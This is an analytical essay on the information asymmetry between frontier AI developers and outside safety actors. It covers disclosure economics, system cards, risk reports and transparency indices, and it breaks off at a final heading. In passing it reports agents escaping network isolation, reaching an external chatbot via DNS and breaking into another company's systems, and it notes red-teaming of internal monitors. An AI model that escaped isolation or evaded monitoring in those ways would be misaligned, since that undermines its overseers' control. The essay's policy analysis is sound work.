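# The information gap between frontier AI developers and outside safety actors

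## What developers know and outsiders do not

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a new developer can enter at any time. Outside safety actors are the evaluators, academics, regulators, journalists and advocates who deal with AI risk and are not employed by a frontier developer. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, what it uses them for, how it trained them and what went wrong in the process. Most outsiders learn these things late, in part, or never. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision holds relevant facts that the other lacks and cannot easily check.

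The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists information asymmetries among the challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. According to the report, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models scored on internal evaluations. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. Independent researchers cannot build their own copy of a leading model to check a developer's claims, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They can study the public models, but the leading companies have more capable systems internally, and findings about the public models may not apply to those.

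### From training to release

A model goes through four stages. In training, the developer fits the model to a very large amount of data and then refines its behaviour. In internal testing, staff measure its abilities and look for dangerous ones. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. At release, customers or the public gain access. The stages overlap considerably, since a company can keep testing and retraining a model that its staff already rely on.

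Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems available only within the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models if the developer uses them for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure. The wider definition is better for questions of safety, because a model on public sale can also generate training data for its successor, and selling the model does not reveal that use to outsiders.

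Most outsiders first see a model when it is released. According to Kwon and Casper, information about a model used only inside the company gets out only when the company chooses. Once a product is released, outsiders learn about it whether or not the company wants them to, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes models spending months in internal use before release, including an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on the leading mathematics olympiad while its release was still months away. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also issue periodic risk reports that include models used only internally.

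A few outside evaluators get access earlier. They have usually had only black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Privileged access covers whatever the public lacks, such as unreleased models, training data, internal records, conversations with staff, or the raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model writes before it answers, which companies usually hide or summarise. In early 2026 the evaluation organisation METR obtained a good deal of this access at the internal-deployment stage, by invitation and for weeks at a time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them. The assessment window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was one month. In March one METR employee also spent three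 weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first work by an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a developer for a period and uses some of its internal systems and records.

The law can also force developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, a defined class of serious events, to the state. In a lawsuit, each side can use discovery to compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, although the court may issue a protective order limiting who sees the material.

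### What stays inside

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) sorts the information asymmetry by the kind of material a company holds. It lists seven sources, including the model itself, data, documentation, usage logs and technical infrastructure. This suits a litigant who has to name what the other side must produce. Sorting by subject is more useful for judging risk, and gives five groups: the capabilities of unreleased models, internal uses and their degree of autonomy, training data and methods, incidents and failed tests, and internal decisions and dissent.

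The most basic gap concerns capabilities, because so much else depends on them. *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a published proof, but it doesn't show them how often the model fails or whether it is equally good at breaking into computers. Published results show only the minimum a model can do, and the company chooses which results to publish.

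On internal uses, outsiders have numbers, but numbers of an awkward kind. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collect what the companies have volunteered. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. How much of all this does a person look at? Anthropic publishes no total, so Pistillo and colleagues had to work backwards:

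- Automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
- They flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
- People review about 50 of them, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%.

OpenAI's figures for coding agents imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of activity was sent for review, at least ten times the other company's share. The difference could reflect closer review at OpenAI or just a different way of counting. Outsiders can't tell which, because each company picks its own metrics and supplies all the data.

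Of the five kinds of information, developers have kept training data and methods secret the longest. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. When a released model will not discuss a dangerous pathogen, an outsider may not know whether the developer removed the knowledge or only trained the model to refuse. The difference matters because a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing the request. Records of how the company processed its data would settle the question, but companies usually limit what they share about them.

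An incident inside a company may leave no trace outside it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach an external chatbot. According to the company's account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Anyone judging whether OpenAI's oversight is fast enough needs these intervals, and only OpenAI's logs contain them. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to learn how it responded. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI stated on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation.

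Developers also know what their own staff think and decide. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. They are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some argue against training new ones at all. The sources are unnamed, and readers cannot estimate from the article how many colleagues agree with them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Outsiders cannot tell from either reply how the internal debate is going.

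### A list of what developers could disclose

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues list questions that a developer could answer about its internally deployed models. They sort the questions into four categories, condensed here.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to running these models; where their abilities diverge from those of public models |
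| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days); what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and control measures; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond; how it revises its practices; who has access |

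Charnock and colleagues identify the four questions they most want a company to answer: how its internal capabilities differ from its public ones, what mitigations are in place, what share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews, and which behaviours it watches for and how it will respond to them. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a high-level version for the public and the sensitive detail reserved for regulators and trusted third parties.

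The list is narrower than the five groups above. It covers almost nothing about the content of training data and nothing about dissent, and recent incidents come up only in the accompanying discussion. It also depends on honest answers. The paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later use a published claim against the company. That seems optimistic, since a written record deters misleading claims only if the truth eventually surfaces by some other route.

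### Who needs which fact

Some existing rules use the amount of computing power that went into training to decide which models they cover. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now raise a model's performance by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold misses. To set a better threshold, a regulator would need to know how capable a company's internal models are and how much computing power the company gives them. Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, since it often needs information about internal systems before it can know what information to demand. Emergency planners have a similar difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues observe that a plan for containing a runaway system might fail if it does not account for AI agents running whole research processes, where a threat could spread without any employee noticing.

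Evaluators need to know as much about a model's surroundings as about the model itself. Whether an agent could escape its restrictions depends on what permissions it has, which monitors watch it and who reads the alerts. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that tests through an external interface reveal little about any of this. Even evaluators with privileged access can lack something crucial. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

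An academic choosing what to work on for the next two years may pick a problem that looks urgent in public models but that a developer has already solved privately, or miss one that is serious in internal models but absent from public ones. Sometimes missing information rules out a project altogether. Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to records of real conversations hampers research on how chatbots affect people's capacity to decide for themselves.

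To check whether a company kept its word, an advocate may need only one fact and its date. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results. The wording of the promise arguably allowed the delay, but during those weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the report was just late or the model hadn't been tested at all.

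### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People who complain about secrecy in AI tend to conflate three things: the information gap between developers and governments, the gap between developers and the public, and facts that nobody knows because the science does not yet exist.

Developers can narrow the information gap with governments without narrowing the gap with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them. SB 53 requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Confidential channels like these may be enough for a regulator, but academics and advocates still can't see the material and must trust that the regulator read and understood it.

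No disclosure rule can close the gap in the science. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot reliably train models to behave as intended, explain why a model produces a given output, or count on tests to find dangerous capabilities before deployment. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations, which are supposed to show whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A developer could publish every score from such evaluations and the public would still not know whether the model is safe, because the developer does not know either. Much of the alarm that Mills reports is about this gap, and the researchers she quotes say that they have not found a method of control.

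Some facts are unknown even to developers because nobody has measured them. Anthropic has said that it did not run extensive evaluations of the human review that follows its automated monitors, so neither the company nor outsiders know how often its reviewers miss real problems. Measuring this requires no scientific advance. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, much as American airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. A duty to report the miss rate would require the company to measure it.

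## Why developers do not disclose everything on their own

Frontier developers meet few of the conditions under which one line of economic theory predicts that the information gap would close without any law. The theory is that if customers and governments assume the worst of a company that says nothing, any company with better news than that has a reason to publish it.

### From used cars to full disclosure

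The theory starts from markets in which sellers know more than buyers, such as the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer even less, and more owners withdraw. At worst, nobody trades. A careful AI developer has a similar problem if outsiders cannot tell it from a careless one, because it pays for safety work and gets no credit for it.

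In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and separate work by Paul Milgrom considered sellers who, unlike Akerlof's, can prove what they know. These sellers may stay silent, but they cannot lie, because buyers can check their claims. The result is nearly the opposite of Akerlof's. The seller with the best product discloses its quality, because buyers would otherwise group it with the rest. The best of the remaining sellers then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down the range of quality, in a process economists call unravelling.

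Suppose five developers have models with risk levels from 1 (the safest) to 5. Each developer knows its own level. Outsiders know there is one developer at each level but not which is which, so they assign every silent developer the average level of the silent group. Each developer wants outsiders to assign it the lowest level possible, and disclosure has no effect on the developer other than revealing its level.

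| Developers still silent | Level outsiders assign to each | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Developer 1 reveals its level, improving from 3 to 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | Developer 2 reveals, improving from 3.5 to 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Developer 3 reveals, improving from 4 to 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | Developer 4 reveals, improving from 4.5 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Developer 5 has nothing to gain by speaking |

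Developer 5 never publishes anything, and outsiders learn its level anyway.

### Where the unravelling stops

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process can stop early if disclosure harms the discloser, for instance because rivals learn from it. Suppose disclosing hurts each developer as much as 1.2 extra risk points would. A developer then discloses only if its true level plus 1.2 is lower than the level outsiders would assume if it stayed silent.

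- With all five silent, the average is 3. Developer 1 would end up at 2.2 by revealing, so it reveals.
- The average of the other four is 3.5. Developer 2 would end up at 3.2, so it reveals too.
- The average of the last three is 4. Developer 3 would end up at 4.2, so it stays silent. Developers 4 and 5 would end up at 5.2 and 6.2, so they also stay silent.

Outsiders treat all three silent developers as a 4, which is too harsh on developer 3 and too lenient on developer 5. They are right that silence is a bad sign on average, but they can no longer tell which developer is the most dangerous.

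Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can also fail when disclosure is free, if outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has the information. Suppose the original five developers are joined by two that have never tested their models and whose expected level is 3. Developers 1, 2 and 3 still reveal their levels. The silent group then consists of developers 4 and 5 and the two untested ones, with an average of 3.75. Developers 4 and 5 would look worse than that if they disclosed, so they stay silent. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) describes such firms as benefiting from the presence of firms that don't know their own risk. The untested firms are judged at 3.75 instead of 3, so they would like to prove their ignorance. The paper assumes that no private auditor could certify this, although a state can compel testimony under oath.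 While outsiders waited for Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they likewise could not tell whether Google had the information.

This reasoning assumes that outsiders can believe what a developer discloses. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm could have a reputable independent body attest to its test results. Without such a check, developer 5 could announce a level of 1. Outsiders would then learn nothing from announcements and would again assign every developer a 3, as in Akerlof's market. Outsiders cannot check many of the figures that frontier developers publish about their internal models.

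Voluntary disclosure also depends on an audience that penalizes silence. In these models that audience is the buyer, who bears the risk and pays less for a dangerous product. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and that companies have few incentives to consider harms that the public bears. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 7,800 filings about AI, made on the form that companies use to report significant events to the American securities regulator. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This is roughly what the theory predicts when silence carries little penalty. However, both studies cover large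 or listed companies in general, so they are weak evidence about the few that build frontier models.

### The incentive not to test

Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory disclosure, the obvious remedy, gives a firm less reason to look for bad news, because it must publish whatever it finds.

The example with the two untested developers shows why. Suppose one of them is equally likely to turn out at any level from 1 to 5. If disclosure is voluntary and it doesn't test, outsiders assign it 3.75. If it tests, it can publish a result of 1, 2 or 3 and withhold a 4 or 5, in which case outsiders still assign it 3.75. Its average after testing is 2.7, which is 1.05 points lower than if it hadn't tested. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result. Outsiders can infer that a silent developer has not tested, and they assign it the expected level of 3. A developer that tests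 must publish whatever it finds, so its average is also 3 and it gains nothing by testing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm that must disclose its test results still gains something from testing, because knowing its risk helps it set a better price. But it always gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. They conclude that either system can be better for society, because a duty to disclose reveals the bad news that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore to more published good news.

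That advantage of voluntary disclosure matters less for dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Outsiders most need the bad results from these tests, and under a voluntary system developers keep those results private. Extra testing still has some value, since a developer that finds a danger can add safeguards without telling anyone. Under a duty to disclose, however, a developer that suspects a bad result may skip the test, or run it half-heartedly and report that it found nothing. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about internal governance, where pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

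The effect of a disclosure duty depends heavily on its wording. Polinsky and Shavell's result is about a duty to report whatever a firm knows. If the law instead requires a firm to run a specified test and report the score, the firm gains nothing by staying ignorant, and they accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better system if a government could regulate testing perfectly. But governments rarely can. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Similarly, a rule might require a test for biological risks without specifying how hard testers must try to draw the relevant knowledge out of the model.

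Liability law also affects the incentive to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring about the risk, while the firm still wants to know how much it will have to pay. But Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The two views are compatible if courts in practice consider what a company knew, because a record of a worrying test would then help the plaintiff.

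*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that requiring developers to report the results of safety evaluations could deter them from speeding up at the expense of safety. Neither this argument nor Polinsky and Shavell's model is backed by measurements of how frontier developers would respond. That model also leaves out some of the reasons developers have for testing, including the need to know what they have built before their own staff rely on it.

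### How firms manage bad news

Declining to test is only one way to keep a risk out of view. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do and how they do it.
- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside the firm as well as outside.
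- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- **Information acknowledgement:** avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

Companies in older industries have hidden evidence that their products caused harm. According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* describes a meeting in December 1953 at which cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than attack the scientific findings directly. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that around 1961 toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of the compounds now called PFAS to enlarged livers in rats,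 and later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Polinsky and Shavell cite the litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx as a case in which liability for failing to disclose was at issue.

The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. On the generation of research, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, cites a document-based Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. On credibility, AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites reporting that suggests Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking. On visibility, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not notify the EU's AI Office of an incident involving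 the software repository RubyGems. It adds that this may be partly because the scope of the legal duty to report is unclear.

These cases show companies controlling how information about their work reaches outsiders. None shows a frontier developer finding a grave danger and hiding it, as DuPont did, and Ezell and Bucknall claim only that developers may have incentives to do so. The tobacco comparison is also inexact in one respect. AlgorithmWatch observes that AI executives have dropped the old call for more research and talk openly about existential risk. A company that warns about AI in general is hardly denying that its products are dangerous, though it can still keep quiet about a particular test.

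Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include requiring experimentation, which would directly address the incentive not to test, as well as protecting people who report risks, limiting confidentiality and expanding legal privileges. Expanded privileges could help if they let a company study a danger without creating evidence for a future lawsuit, but they could also keep the findings from a court that needed them.

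### The case for secrecy

Developers also have good reasons to keep some things private, and Charnock and colleagues describe the main ones for internal models. If a developer discloses how an internal model relates to its public ones, competitors can learn about a new training run well before release. A description of where models work in the training pipeline can reveal a proprietary method. Details of monitoring systems, and of the attacks that defeated them, could help an intruder or a misaligned model evade monitoring. Some test results are also hazardous to publish, since a full account of how testers extracted instructions for a weapon can partly serve as instructions itself.

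Another reason is that disclosure can spur rivals. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Anthropic gave a version of this reason in 2023, when it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The concern is serious, but developers apply it unevenly. Anthropic now publishes the share of its AI research that Claude leads, a figure that could spur competitors.

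The usual reply is tiered disclosure, with summaries for the public and sensitive facts for regulators or auditors. Developers have accepted the principle. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes a company commitment to public transparency, with an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the same commitment, companies should still share the detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell auditors about a new model family first and the public after a short delay, and could publish its computing use as a normalised figure instead of a raw total. It could also describe its alignment training openly, because that rarely exposes a specific weakness, and share the design of its monitors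 only with people bound by confidentiality.

Sharing information in tiers addresses concerns about trade secrets, security and hazardous detail well, and concerns about racing fairly well. It does less about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality limits damage to a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. Because tiers can protect trade secrets, a company that refuses even a confidential channel needs a better reason than that. Charnock and colleagues let developers decide for now which facts go in which tier, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, wants information channels "precisely scoped". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours "trust but verify", which combines publication requirements with independent checks on companies'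 safety claims.

In the worked example, confidentiality reduces what a developer loses by disclosing. If developers lost less than half a point by telling a regulator, instead of 1.2, developers 3 and 4 would both disclose their levels, and the regulator could infer developer 5's level from its silence. The regulator would then know all five levels, provided it could check them. The public would still know only the first two.

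## What developers publish about themselves

The public learns about frontier models largely from documents their developers write. Developers pick the tests, describe the results and decide what to leave out, within any legal limits.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers normally publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, on the day they release the model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed everything Anthropic had made public about Claude 4, its flagship in May 2025. They found the results of risk tests, evidence of how well the safeguards worked and the names of the outside parties that had assessed risks, but nothing on how much data or computing power Anthropic had used. Other companies' cards have similar gaps, and many omit even the model's size and architecture.

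Outsiders can compare a model with its card once the model is on sale, unless the developer restricts access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Everyone else has to rely on what OpenAI and those users choose to reveal.

A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will handle dangerous models. It usually includes levels of risk, called thresholds, at which the company would add safeguards or hold a model back. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, rules for risk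 reports and commitments relating to competitors.

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a company's framework line by line, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals on its roadmap. One was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The public knows that the report exists, but not what Anthropic's staff concluded.

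Anthropic (2026) introduced risk reports in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February. Unlike a system card, a risk report is not tied to a launch. The first one, published the same month, assesses a few catastrophic risks based on what the company's systems can do and what protections are in place. It is about 100 pages long, and its appendices include one on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and one with the full list of Claude models. Anthropic redacted one appendix entirely, including its title.

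GovAI considers the roadmap and the risk reports valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Since late April the policy has allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors, to request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. If he is right about the flexibility, outsiders have fewer fixed commitments to hold Anthropic to and depend more on the risk reports to find out what it did.

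### Late and missing documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a system card in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI released another prominent model, GPT-4.1, with no card at all that April. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, but outsiders would have looked for the evidence in a system card.

Companies are much more willing to publish tests of what a model can do than tests of its risks. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined in 2025, 12 disclosed capability tests, while only four published the results of risk tests at release. The four included Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model and disclosing a risk could help someone sue the company.

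OpenAI's 2026 summaries of its training data suggest that a legal deadline can influence the timing of disclosure more than a model's release date does. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, although the model came out the previous December. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated one day earlier. European penalties for failing to meet such disclosure duties began on 2 August. The summaries were late, but they cover the types and quantities of data, about which OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing a year before.

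### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored companies' disclosures since 2023. Their index has 100 questions about each company's flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. Each satisfactory public answer earns one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including tests for risk, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

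Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports answering the questions. The team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources, and used an AI agent to find information the researchers had missed. Two team members scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

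A point means that the scorers found a sufficient answer, but nobody checked whether the answer was true. Publishing terms of use earns as many points as publishing the results of risk tests.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
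| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the figures in the table produce the paper's published average of 40.69.

### Why the average fell

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41. Changes in method explain much of both the rise and the fall, so the averages alone don't show that companies opened up and then closed again.

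In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and each company revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Much of the rise in disclosure came from the researchers' requests.

Nearly two-thirds of the later 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the index covers. The 2025 edition added four companies, which averaged 21.5, and left out five from 2024. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025.

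Harder questions could explain some or all of the remaining six points. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revisions, mergers or splits of old ones. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. A few questions became easier. For instance, a company now has to name only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

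The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the Stanford centre that helps run the project. Mistral, which wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. The other eight companies lost about two points on average.

The new questions are a less convincing explanation for the decline among frontier developers. Scores for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four scored in both years, fell by 13.5 points on average, while IBM's and Writer's rose on the same new questions. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but omitted all three in 2025. Separating real withdrawal from harder marking would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions.

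### The most opaque areas

Companies earned on average only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power, but 69% for their acceptable use policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for what went into their models.

No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. This weakens even the results that companies publish freely, because a model can score well on a test if its training data included the answers.

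The most open companies do not have the most dangerous models. IBM said its model cost about $10 million, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power to train.

The index partly supports the theory that companies disclose more when buyers penalise them for withholding information. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on the model's faults, so it has reason to ask questions. The evidence is limited, though, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored between 31 and 46.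 Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one.

These scores are becoming dated. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 edition on 13 October 2026, and that edition covers models companies selected in May 2025. It predates Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's training data summaries. It also scores only released models, so even a perfect score would reveal little about what a company runs internally.

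### Scoring promises and safety practices

Other researchers have used public documents to judge whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made voluntary pledges to the White House, beginning in 2023. On average, the companies earned little more than half the available marks. They did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft. According to Wan and colleagues, 11 of the 16 had published nothing on this by the end of 2024.

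A company may have excellent security and never describe it, so the study measures evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. Still, it was easy to get some companies to disclose more. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections against theft, partly because they had been asked. The study and the index cover different groups of companies, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, were among those that answered.

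The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades safety practices more broadly. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mainly on company disclosures, research and reporting, but also used a survey that five of the companies completed.

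The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The top three all received their best grades for information sharing, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for each of the others. Their worst grades were for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, and none of the three scored above a D+ there.

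Reviewers can give more credit to companies that publish more. xAI, which didn't answer the survey, could have received a low grade because its practices are poor or because it says little about them. The reviewers' low marks for existential safety are more informative for companies that publish a lot, since those companies had the opportunity to show a convincing plan.

### Anthropic's measure of research led by Claude

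In 2026 developers also began to publish measurements of their own research. Anthropic reported what share of its AI research and development Claude leads, which gives outsiders a trend they could not have estimated themselves. Outsiders can examine the company's definition of leading a task, but they can't repeat the measurement, because that requires judging each task against the definition using the company's internal records.

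The share also depends on how the company divides and weighs the work. Suppose Claude leads nine one-hour tasks in a project and a person leads the only other task, which takes 27 hours. Claude then leads 90% of the tasks but only 25% of the hours. Neither percentage measures how much faster the project went, because correcting mistakes may use up the time people save. An outside assessor with a random sample of tasks and their logs could check the classification without making any of the work public.

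### OpenAI's pretraining figures

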